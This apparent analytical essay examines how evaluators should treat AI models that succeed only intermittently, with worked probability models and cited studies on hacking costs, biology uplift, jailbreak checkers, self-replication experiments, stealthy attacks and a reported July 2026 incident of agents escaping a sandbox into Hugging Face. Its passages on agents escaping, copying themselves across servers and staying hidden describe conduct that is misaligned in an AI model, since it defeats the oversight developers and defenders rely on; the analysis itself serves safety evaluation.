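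As with the Linux kernel, a real flaw in Firefox doesn't always give an attacker a way in. The two attacks that Opus 4.6 built cost about $2,000 each and worked only in a test environment with some security features removed. Mozilla says that a single serious flaw usually isn't enough to compromise the browser, because an attacker also has to get past other layers of defence. Mozilla rates most flaws by how they make the program crash and rarely builds an exploit to confirm the rating. That makes sense for a defender, who would rather fix a harmless flaw than spend money proving it harmless. But an attacker gains nothing from a flaw he can't exploit, so he has to pay to build a working exploit.

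An attacker can skip other stages, though. The full model includes the cost of preparing a fix and the cost to maintainers of reviewing and releasing it, and an attacker pays neither. He can also stop once he has one flaw that works, while maintainers have to deal with every real one. Many defenders don't manage to do that. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026) reports a survey by the security company ProjectDiscovery, in which nearly half of the security teams at large organisations said they closed or postponed findings without fully verifying them. Among those teams, 57% said at least three-quarters of the findings they did check were real.

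### Checks in a laboratory

Computers can run software thousands of times, on copies, with the same result each time. Laboratory biology offers few checks of that kind. A person may have to spend days or weeks, and use up materials, to test a set of instructions. If the test fails, they may not know whether the instructions were wrong or they contaminated the sample.

This second source of failure makes each check less informative and more expensive. Suppose a novice thinks a set of instructions is 50% likely to be correct and that he would succeed with correct instructions one time in four. If he tries them and fails, he should still think they are 43% likely to be correct. After four failures, he should still think they are 24% likely to be correct. The expected cost per success also rises to (c + s·v)/(p·e), where e is the chance of carrying out correct instructions successfully. In this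 example, the cost is four times as high.

The best evidence on novices in a laboratory comes from a randomised trial cited in Musheno's primer, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Before assigning the groups, the researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using language models.

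The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. They could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with access to AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

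The trial had too few successes to support firm conclusions. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but even the group without models fell far below its planned rate. At the observed rates, they calculate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some secondary results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded against 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the model group got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A pooled analysis of the tasks, designed after the results came in, estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

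The trial also used mid-2025 models, including the Claude 4 series, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 arriving only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since models, tools and people's skill in using them all change. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real novice would have to do.

It found that models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for the DNA task. People with models asked for their first materials sooner than people without them, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Their confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth. These findings fit the idea that novices took bad advice because they couldn't recognise it.

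But the researchers didn't test that idea directly. They didn't ask participants to sort good advice from bad, include experts for comparison, or compare people who had a reliable check with people who didn't. Both groups could send off DNA samples every day and get the sequences back within 24 hours, which is a better check than many people working alone would have. The trial therefore can't show how much a better check would have helped, or how badly novices would do with no check.

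### Whether a novice can use unreliable advice

Some people argue that intermittent ability gives novices little uplift, because a model that is right one time in five helps only those who can recognise the right answer, and novices can't. Hong and colleagues use a version of this argument to explain why models do so well on biology tests but helped so little in their laboratory. An expert can discard a bad suggestion and ask a better question, while a novice may not notice that an answer is wrong or incomplete.

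Unreliable advice can still help a person who can't judge it, because he can often test it. If an AI's suggested commands for breaking into a server work one time in five, a novice can try five of them on a copy of the server and see whether any work, without understanding them. In a laboratory he has no such quick, easy test, so his inability to judge the advice beforehand matters a great deal.

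In a group with one competent biologist or programmer, novices can collect suggestions for the expert to sort. The AI then helps mostly by saving the expert's time, which is still useful, but the threat model is no longer a lone novice. Experts make mistakes too. When Heelan reread o3's reports on the flaw he had found by hand, he saw that some of them had noticed a problem with his own proposed fix. He doubts that he would have read every report carefully enough to spot this if he had relied on o3 from the start, because so many of the reports were false.

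Models can do some of the checking. In the invented version of Heelan's first run, suppose that a second model reads each report for one dollar, passes 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, and the specialist checks only those that pass. The cost per confirmed success falls from 456 dollars to about 151, though the user loses one correct report in ten. But if the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first and passes 80% of the false reports, the cost falls only to about 423 dollars. A model's check is therefore more convincing when the model can run something, as in Mozilla's system, than when it only rereads the text. For example, a model might find a wrong reagent by rereading laboratory instructions, but it wouldn't detect a contaminated dish that way.

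The novice can also ask many times and compare the answers. This works when the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and never gives the same wrong answer twice. In five attempts, the right answer will appear at least twice about 66% of the time. If the model is right 1% of the time, that chance falls to about 0.1%. In Heelan's first run, the most common answer was that the code had no flaw, so a majority vote would have discarded all eight correct reports.

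Comparing different tools has a similar drawback. The low agreement reported in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) could mean that most findings were false, or that each tool found real flaws the others missed. Someone who trusted only the findings on which tools agreed would discard the other 95% without learning which was true.

### What a lax checker lets through

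These calculations assume a checker that makes no mistakes. Real checkers approve some wrong outputs, and this matters more when success is rare. The table shows the share of approved outputs that are correct if every attempt yields a candidate and the checker approves every correct one.

| Success rate p | Checker passes 5% of wrong outputs | Checker passes 0.1% of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
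| 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

A checker that is good enough for a model that succeeds half the time can be nearly useless for one that succeeds one time in a thousand. Relying on rare successes therefore requires a stricter checker, which usually costs more.

Lax checkers also mislead evaluators. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, 100 times each, without any special wording. They counted a request as successful if at least one of its 100 responses passed the checker. All 50 requests succeeded under a checker that approved any response without common refusal phrases, such as an apology. The success rate was 80% with a trained classifier, 50% with a language model that judged whether the response was specific and convincing, and about 42% when the researchers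 read the responses themselves.

By the researchers' own reading, the keyword check counted 29 requests as successes when they had produced nothing useful. Some of the responses that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request. The 42% figure is informal because it rests on a subjective judgement without written criteria, and the model that judged the responses had not been independently validated on this task. Even so, the gap between 42% and 100% is far too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

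Repeated attempts make the problem worse, because each new attempt gives the checker another chance to be wrong. If a checker wrongly approves a share f of bad responses, independently each time, the chance that it approves at least one of k bad responses is

1 − (1 − f)^k,

which has the same form as pass@k. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate and 50 responses, which would credit about 39.5% of requests even if no response were any good. An evaluator who validates a checker on single responses and then uses it to pick the best of 100 can therefore report a large capability that doesn't exist.

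The errors don't affect every method equally, so they can also change which method looks best. The researchers tested a jailbreak that translates a request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back into English. Its success rate was 96.0% by the keyword check and 2.7% by the judging model. When they inspected 50 answers from Vicuna, another small model, 31 merely repeated the request in English. Checkers that seem stricter can instead miss successes. A jailbreak based on science-fiction stories had a success rate of 0% by the trained classifier and 37.3% by the judging model.

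The same problem arises in software when nobody can write a complete test. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* describes a dispute over how well models repair complex flaws. A study by 1Password found that they removed the flaw without materially changing the program's behaviour only 26.0% of the time. Its critics object that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and they report that 86% of the patches blocked the attack supplied with the flaw. It is easy to test whether a patch blocks a known attack, but a patch that passes can still leave the flaw open to a different one. According to the 1Password study, confirming that a patch is completely correct often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. When it does, checking a model's many attempts may take more work than writing the patch without the model.

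## Tasks that need consistent success

The thief needs only one break-in to work, and he loses only money and time when an attempt fails. Other tasks fail if any part of them fails. A model that manages a company's network alone for a month, or tries to stay hidden on one, has to get a long series of decisions right. People who think intermittent success shouldn't count usually have tasks like these in mind.

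### Chains of steps

Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model gets each one right with probability q whatever happened before, and that any mistake ends the attempt. The model then completes the task with probability

q^n.

If every step must succeed and failures are independent, a model with a 95% success rate per step completes a 32-step task about 19% of the time. With a 90% success rate per step, it completes the task about 3% of the time, and with 99%, about 72%.

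AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps, and no model could finish it on fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI reported complete attacks in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and in 6 of 10 in May. If the steps were independent and equally hard, the success rate per step would have been about 96.3% in April and 98.4% in May, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would be enough to double the overall success rate. Two sets of ten attempts are too few to show that the rate doubled, because any underlying rate between 26% and 65% fits both results.

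### Noticing and undoing mistakes

The formula assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. If the model can check each step before going on, and retry it if it fails, its chance of success can be much higher. A step that succeeds half the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of succeeding within five tries, so a chain of 32 such steps succeeds about 36% of the time. Without retries, the chain succeeds about once in 4 billion attempts.

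Repeating only the failed step also takes far less work than starting again. If each step succeeds half the time, completing 32 steps takes 64 attempts on average when only failed steps are repeated, but about 8.6 billion when every mistake means going back to the beginning.

Real checks miss some mistakes, and some mistakes are permanent. Let f be the share of mistakes that are fatal, either because the model doesn't notice them or because it can't undo them. Each try at a step ends well with probability q, ends badly with probability f(1 − q), and otherwise leaves the model where it was, free to try again. If it can keep trying, the step eventually ends well with probability

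q / (q + f(1 − q)).

Raising this to the 32nd power gives the chance of completing the whole task.

| Share of mistakes that are fatal | Model right on 50% of tries | Model right on 95% of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 1 in 4 billion | 19% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 72% |
| 5% | 21% | 92% |
| 1% | 73% | 98% |

A model that gets half its steps wrong but recovers from 99% of its mistakes does about as well as one that gets 95% of its steps right and recovers from 80% of its mistakes. An evaluator who measures only how often a model gets a step right will miss the effect of recovery.

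Human supervision makes consistent success less necessary when the person notices errors that the model misses or can reverse ones that it can't. Some people therefore separate tasks where a person uses a model as a tool from tasks where a model works alone, but this doesn't reliably show which tasks need consistent success. An agent that writes software with good tests and saved versions can find and undo most of its errors with nobody watching. A supervisor who looks only at the finished work on Friday is too late to fix a decision that went wrong on Monday, and nobody can take back an email after the recipient has read it.

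Models have become better at recovering from mistakes, although the evidence is partly impressionistic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read a sample of failed attempts by older and newer agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that the newer agents adapted to mistakes much more often instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked. They still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for information.

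Some tasks give almost no feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a model can't tell a good design from a bad one, retrying doesn't help, because it won't know which attempt to keep.

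### How success falls with length

To measure how much harder longer tasks are for a model, METR gives it tasks that skilled people have also done, and fits a curve relating its success rate to the time people took. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the human completion times at which the curve passes those success rates.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as the forum user tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*. More recent horizons are longer and less certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists an early version of Claude Mythos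 Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

At its 50% horizon, a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, rather than having an even chance on each. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites METR data in which 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a single task were all successes or all failures. Independent attempts would have given about 60%. Retrying therefore helps less than the 50% suggests.

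Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the fall in success. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggests that each minute of a task, measured in human time, carries the same chance of ending the attempt. If T is the 50% horizon, a model completes a task of length t with probability

0.5^(t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. A model with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work correctly has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at another success rate p is the 50% horizon, T, multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5), so the predicted 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord thought close enough given the noise.

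METR fits a different curve, 1/(1 + (t/T)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The table compares the two curves for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with β set so that the 80% horizon on METR's curve is a fifth of its 50% horizon.

| Success rate required | Ord's constant failure rate | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 2.4 hours |
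| 90% | 1.8 hours | 56 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 14 seconds |

On either curve, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person a day and a half succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks that take a few minutes. The bottom rows are extrapolation, though. Kwa and colleagues say they can't confidently measure horizons even at 95% success, because they have too few tasks.

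Ord calculates that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every four months, as METR's later measurements suggest, the delay is about two years.

A constant failure rate suggests that fatal mistakes happen at a steady rate. Ord also took it as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes, but that doesn't follow from the shape of the curve. With recovery, each step still ends well with some fixed probability, so success still falls exponentially with task length, only more slowly.

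People in METR's tests did better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. About half succeeded at 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but more than 20% actually succeeded. They may have been better at correcting mistakes, or the average may have combined strong and weak workers, with the strong ones accounting for most successes on long tasks.

### Does an agent become safer as it goes on?

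Other researchers then fitted more flexible curves and concluded that AI agents, too, fail less often per minute as a task continues. Ord revised his view in February 2026 to accept this. If his revised view is right, very long unattended tasks are more achievable than his first model implied, because an agent that gets through the first few hours is less likely to fail in each minute after that.

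Zhao objects that the horizon curve can't support that conclusion. Suppose that half of METR's tasks are easy, so that a model gets through each hour of them with probability 90%, and the other half are hard, with a probability of 30%. The model then succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks, so its failure rate appears to drop from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second. The failure rate on each task hasn't changed, but most of the hard tasks have already failed by the second hour, so those that remain are mostly easy.

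Repeated attempts can help to separate these explanations. If the failure rate stays constant throughout each task, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk of failure as one attempt at a two-hour task, so the chance that both attempts succeed should equal the success rate at two hours. In the example, both are 45%. If the failure rate rises during a task, a two-hour task is harder than two one-hour attempts, so the chance that both attempts succeed will match the single-attempt success rate for a task shorter than two hours.

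When Zhao applied the test to METR's data, two successes in a row were about as hard for the strongest models as one success on a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. That suggests the risk of failure rises as a task goes on. In the newer of METR's two datasets, however, the result disappeared for tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one that carries on, but long tasks may be harder throughout. Zhao used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code, and no other group has yet confirmed the analysis. The conclusion that a horizon curve alone can't show agents becoming safer is much firmer than the conclusion that risk rises during a task.

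The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, and that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. Splitting a 30-minute task into shorter pieces may therefore improve reliability little, and the table's figures for the highest success rates may be too optimistic. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would change the doubling time by less than 10%.

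Results on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work, either. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons on real research tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. He attributes much of the gap to automatically scored tests, which leave out the messier parts of a job. Mistakes are also hardest to notice in those parts.

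### Stages and whole chains

For an AI system to spread without human help, it would have to get computing power, copy itself onto it, start the copy and keep it running. AISI's RepliBench tests these abilities separately and scores each over ten attempts. On 15 of the 20 task groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

If attempts are independent, a system that succeeds on only 6.7% of them has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. With one attempt at each stage, it would complete four stages in a row about twice in 100,000 tries. If it could try each stage ten times and recognise a success, the chance would be 0.5^4, or about 6%. The RepliBench score therefore describes a system that can retry, which a real one may not be able to do at every stage.

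In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a deliberately weak server, copy a language model onto it and get the copy working. They left out attempts in which the model refused.

| Model | Full control of the server | Working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% |
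| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

The Claude models copied Qwen3.5-122B because nobody outside Anthropic can copy Claude itself. The newest of the three Claude models completed the chain more than 13 times as often as the oldest, but a test of the break-in alone would have shown almost no difference among the three.

One unreliable stage can greatly lower the success rate of the whole chain. Opus 4.5 started the copy in 26 of 37 attempts, but the copy answered requests in only 6 of those. Opus 4.6 succeeded at that last stage 29 times out of 34. If Opus 4.5 had matched that rate and nothing else had changed, it would have completed the chain in about 60% of attempts instead of 16%.

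The larger Qwen model failed most often at the handover from breaking in to copying, which worked in 15 of 30 cases. If it had noticed the failures and tried the handover up to five times, its overall success rate might have risen from 19% to about 37%. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to running out of working memory or time, not to a lack of ability. Better software might prevent many of them, though the researchers didn't test this.

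They also had copies attack new servers. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 19% of attempts on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At those rates, it would get through all three in a row about once in 930 starts. But the researchers saved the machine's state after each success and began the next round from there, which reduces the work to about 32 attempts on single servers. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread across three new machines in under three hours after a single prompt. This shows that such spread is possible, but one run isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

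These servers had no defences, each had one known kind of weakness, and the prompt identified the target. In the first round, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of its attempts, so it made a working copy in only 7% of all its attempts.

### When a failure ends the chance

Mistakes rarely carry a penalty in METR's tasks, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own warning about this. Irregular accepts that in a real attack, a failure may alert the defenders or cause the attacker to lose access.

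The formula for fatal mistakes covers this as well. Let p be the success rate of an attempt, and let a be the chance that a failed attempt raises an alarm that ends the opportunity. Someone who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + a(1 − p)).

| Success rate | 1% of failures raise the alarm | 10% do | All do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% | 10% |
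| 50% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Retrying makes up for a low success rate only if each attempt is less likely to raise an alarm than to succeed, or about equally likely to do either. The hypothetical thief, whose model succeeds 1% of the time, would do very well against a firm that never checks its logs but badly against one that notices one in ten failures.

Even a successful attack can expose the attacker. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tested eight models against 14 practice targets modelled on real mistakes by hacking agents. The prompt didn't ask for stealth. A solved task counted as safe only if a panel of three AI judges found that the model had worked discreetly, without leaking secrets, doing needless damage or making unnecessary noise. The models solved the task in 68% of runs and did so safely in 44%.

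The judges agreed with one another in 88% of cases, but Dawson and Wood did not compare them with human experts or real monitoring software. A safe solve is therefore one that the panel approved, which is weaker evidence than an attack that real defenders failed to detect. The last column below gives the chance, estimated from Dawson and Wood's results, that someone who keeps trying gets a safe solve before a reckless one.

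| Model | Cost per solve | Cost per safe solve | Safe solves per run | Safe solve comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $0.31 | $0.54 | 50.4% | 58% |
| Kimi K3 | $0.32 | $0.55 | 52.5% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.72 | $1.08 | 53.8% | 66% |
| Trinity Large | $0.76 | $0.90 | 34.8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.12 | $2.05 | 34.8% | 55% |

Requiring discretion raises the cost per solve by 20% to 80%, but every figure is still about two dollars or less. The cost per safe solve assumes that the attacker can continue after a reckless solve. If a reckless solve ends the opportunity, the models rank differently. Trinity ties for last on safe solves per run, but it is the best of the five for an attacker who can retry only until the first reckless solve, because it usually fails rather than succeeding recklessly.

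The last column is optimistic because it assumes failed runs go unnoticed and averages over all the tasks. On one task, the models reached the goal in 70% of runs but never did so safely. For an attacker who needs discretion on that task, the measured cost of a success has no upper limit, rather than being a dollar or two.

Staying hidden is harder still, because the system must avoid detection at every step and can't retry after a failure. A system with a 99% chance of escaping notice each day has about a 3% chance of staying hidden for a year. At 99.9% a day, the chance is 69%. So a threat model in which an AI system hides on someone else's computers for months depends on a level of reliability that ten test attempts can't measure.

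### One chance, and a thousand agents

Misuse seems to reward occasional success and autonomy seems to demand consistency. Neither rule survives the mixed cases.

A thief with a stolen password that will work only once has a 1% chance if his model succeeds 1% of the time, so he needs reliability as much as any unattended agent does. But if he can build a faithful copy of the server, he can have the model make hundreds of attempts on the copy until it finds a method that works, then use that method once on the real server. If 80% of the methods that work on the copy also work on the original, enough practice raises his chance from 1% to about 80%.

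A thief can't always practise a break-in beforehand. He may know too little about the server to copy it, or his plan may depend on deceiving a particular employee who will report the first suspicious call. He then depends on his success rate on a single attempt. A low rate protects society less if there are many thieves, because a thousand of them, each with one chance at a different firm and a 1% success rate, would break in about ten times in total.

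Occasional success can be enough on a long, unsupervised task when many agents attempt it and one success would do the harm. Suppose an agent working alone manages to escape from a developer's computers once in 1,000 attempts. Most people would call it unable to escape, but if a developer runs 1,000 of these agents and each makes one independent attempt, the chance that at least one escapes is about 63%.

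Large groups of this sort already exist. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files even though they were supposed to be isolated.

The 63% above is for independent attempts. Agents that communicate are more likely to succeed, because one that finds a way through can tell the rest. Copies of the same model may also share a blind spot, so that all 1,000 fail at the same step. And one agent's failure can expose the others. If each failure has a 1% chance of raising an alarm that stops them all, and the agents take turns, the chance of an escape drops from 63% to less than 10%. If they all act at once, the alarm may come too late to stop any of them.

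An AI system that copies itself can spread even if most of its attacks fail, provided each copy attacks enough servers. If each working copy attacks m new servers and succeeds against each with probability p, it produces m × p new copies on average. The population tends to grow if that number is above one and to die out if it is below. At the 19% success rate that Air and colleagues measured on their first server, each copy would need to attack at least six servers for the population to grow. At the 6% they measured on their third, it would need to attack at least 17.

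Replication would be fast compared with detection. Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. The supply of targets would limit the spread, because each copy needs a server that is vulnerable, reachable and equipped with suitable chips. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle, but they didn't test whether a model could do it.

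## What a run of failures can rule out

Evaluators often see no successes and want to report a rule-out, a finding that a model lacks a capability or stays below a threshold. Suppose a new model fails all 100 of its runs against the test server.

### No successes in a hundred attempts

As with retrying, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate. To be 95% confident, the evaluator rejects every rate at which such a run of failures would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate left is the one that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the upper bound is

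p ≈ 3/n.

After 100 straight failures, the success rate could still be about 3%, and after 1,000 it could still be about 0.3%. The earlier model breaks in on 1% of attempts, so more than a third of evaluators who tried it 100 times would see only failures.

A thief who succeeds on 3% of attempts has about a 95% chance of getting in if he can make 100. An evaluator who has seen n failures therefore can't rule out that a thief with n attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting in. To show that the thief's chance of getting in is below 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many failures as the thief has attempts, or about 5,800 if he can make 100.

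This is a worst case, not a forecast. After 100 failures, someone who began by thinking every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would put the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts at about 50%. Someone with good reason to think the task impossible would put it much lower.

### What it costs to rule out a price

The same reasoning gives a bound on the expected cost per success. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that a success costs more than B dollars on average. If each attempt costs c dollars and a success costs exactly B, the success rate is c/B. An evaluator who spends S dollars makes S/c attempts, and they all fail with probability

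(1 − c/B)^(S/c) ≈ e^(−S/B).

This falls to 5% when S is about 3B, whatever the price of an attempt, so the evaluator has to spend about 3B without a success.

| Cost per success to rule out | Failures needed at $1 an attempt | Failures needed at $40 an attempt | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2,995 | 74 | about $3,000 |
| $10,000 | 29,956 | 748 | about $30,000 |

If one attempt succeeds, the evaluator needs to spend about 4.7B in total to rule out the same price. The result also covers only the task tested. If a firm's customer records would sell for a million dollars, a thief could profit at any expected cost below that, and an evaluator would need to spend about three million dollars on failed attempts against that firm's server to show that the model can't make the theft profitable.

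The result assumes that attempts are independent. If all of an evaluator's attempts fell during an outage like the one in Erdem's experiment, thousands of failures would show nothing about the model's skill.

Inferring a limit from a run of failures also assumes that the evaluator used the best available prompt and tools. If a criminal's set-up succeeds 20 times as often at the same price per attempt, $30,000 of failed attempts by the evaluator shows only that the criminal's successes cost more than $500 each. METR's *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks* therefore warns that its results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", since other people could train the model further, write better software around it or build it special tools. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) includes the same limit in a mathematical model of testing.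 The evaluator in that model reports the highest level of danger at which any test succeeded, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

Finally, this reasoning assumes that the evaluator and the attacker pay the same price. If prices fall tenfold, the $30,000 of failures rules out only costs below $1,000 for the attacker. If the attacker also has the better set-up, the failures rule out only costs below $50.

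### Estimating rates too small to observe

Because direct testing can take so many attempts, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two indirect methods in 2024. One divides a task into milestones that the model must pass in order. The evaluator starts the model at each milestone as if it had already passed the earlier ones, measures how often it passes that one, and multiplies the rates together. If a task has four milestones and the model passes each 10% of the time, it would complete the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts, but 100 runs at each milestone would give about ten successes at each.

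When the model can't pass a milestone, an expert helps it. At each step, the model produces several possible outputs, which the evaluator sorts from most to least probable, and the expert picks the first that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number i in the list, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

1 / (i × (i + 1)).

Picking the first option divides the estimate by 2, picking the second divides it by 6, and picking the third divides it by 12. The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to one, so they serve as a guess at how likely the model was to take each option on its own.

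In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete, to compare the estimates with measured rates. They made 100 full attempts at each task and 100 runs at each milestone. For the expert method, they made three runs per task, with 16 options at every step. The table shows five of the tasks.

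| Task | Measured success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program, run it and change it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Follow a trail of puzzles through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

Højmark and colleagues found that the milestone estimates were accurate when success required the right answer at every milestone, in order. When they counted any attempt with the right final answer, all ten estimates were too low, and for seven tasks the measured rate was above the method's 97.5% upper estimate. The method misses every route that skips a milestone or takes them in a different order. On the test server, the milestones might be finding the login page, guessing a password and gaining control, but a model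 could skip all three by finding a forgotten backup of the customer records. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a natural order, which favoured the method, and they expect larger errors on complex real tasks.

On most tasks, the milestone estimate was too low by a factor of two or less. It was 30 times too low on the program-changing task, the only one of the ten where success was rare, and so the closest to the cases the method is meant for. Three successes in 100 attempts could reflect a true rate as low as about 0.6%, but even that is twice the method's upper estimate of 0.3%. One task isn't enough to show that errors generally grow as success gets rarer.

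The expert method did much worse. Its estimates barely tracked the measured rates and were always too low. The doubling task has eight milestones. If a model needed no help and its first option was right at all eight, the method would estimate its success rate at 1/2^8, or 0.4%. It gave the same estimate for a task the model completed 96% of the time.

Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula could convert the expert's choices into reliable success rates. If trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", are added to an easy task, each one halves the estimate but barely changes the real success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task gets the same estimate as a hard one.

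Both methods therefore err in the direction that matters most for a rule-out, because they make a model look less capable than it is.

### What failed milestones leave open

Milestone tests can also end with no successes. On a task called "Implement paper", Phuong and colleagues ran two early Gemini models ten times from the start of each of four milestones, and every unguided run failed. They put the success rate of a complete attempt below 1 in 2,700. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) finds that what this record implies about someone who keeps trying depends on how much progress each failed attempt erases.

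Suppose the model passes each milestone 8.8% of the time. It would then have a 2.5% chance of failing all 40 runs, so 40 failures can't rule out this rate at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 16,600 tries, and the chance of finishing the task stays below 1% for 166 complete attempts. If the model keeps the milestones it has passed and retries only the current one after a failure, the chance goes above 1% on the 11th try and reaches about 98% by the 100th.

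The number of failures needed to rule out a risk depends on whether progress carries over between tries. For a task with four milestones, an evaluator might want to show that a million tries have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that about 1,200 failures are enough if every failure erases all progress, but about 16 million are needed if progress carries over. An evaluator who reports only the success rate of complete attempts leaves out whether an attacker could save progress, for example by keeping a working password.

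These calculations assume that the model never does better in real use than it does from the states the evaluator prepared. The milestone runs can't test this assumption, which would be false if the model found a different route, improved as it went along, or succeeded repeatedly for the same reason.

### Forecasting from the most successful prompts

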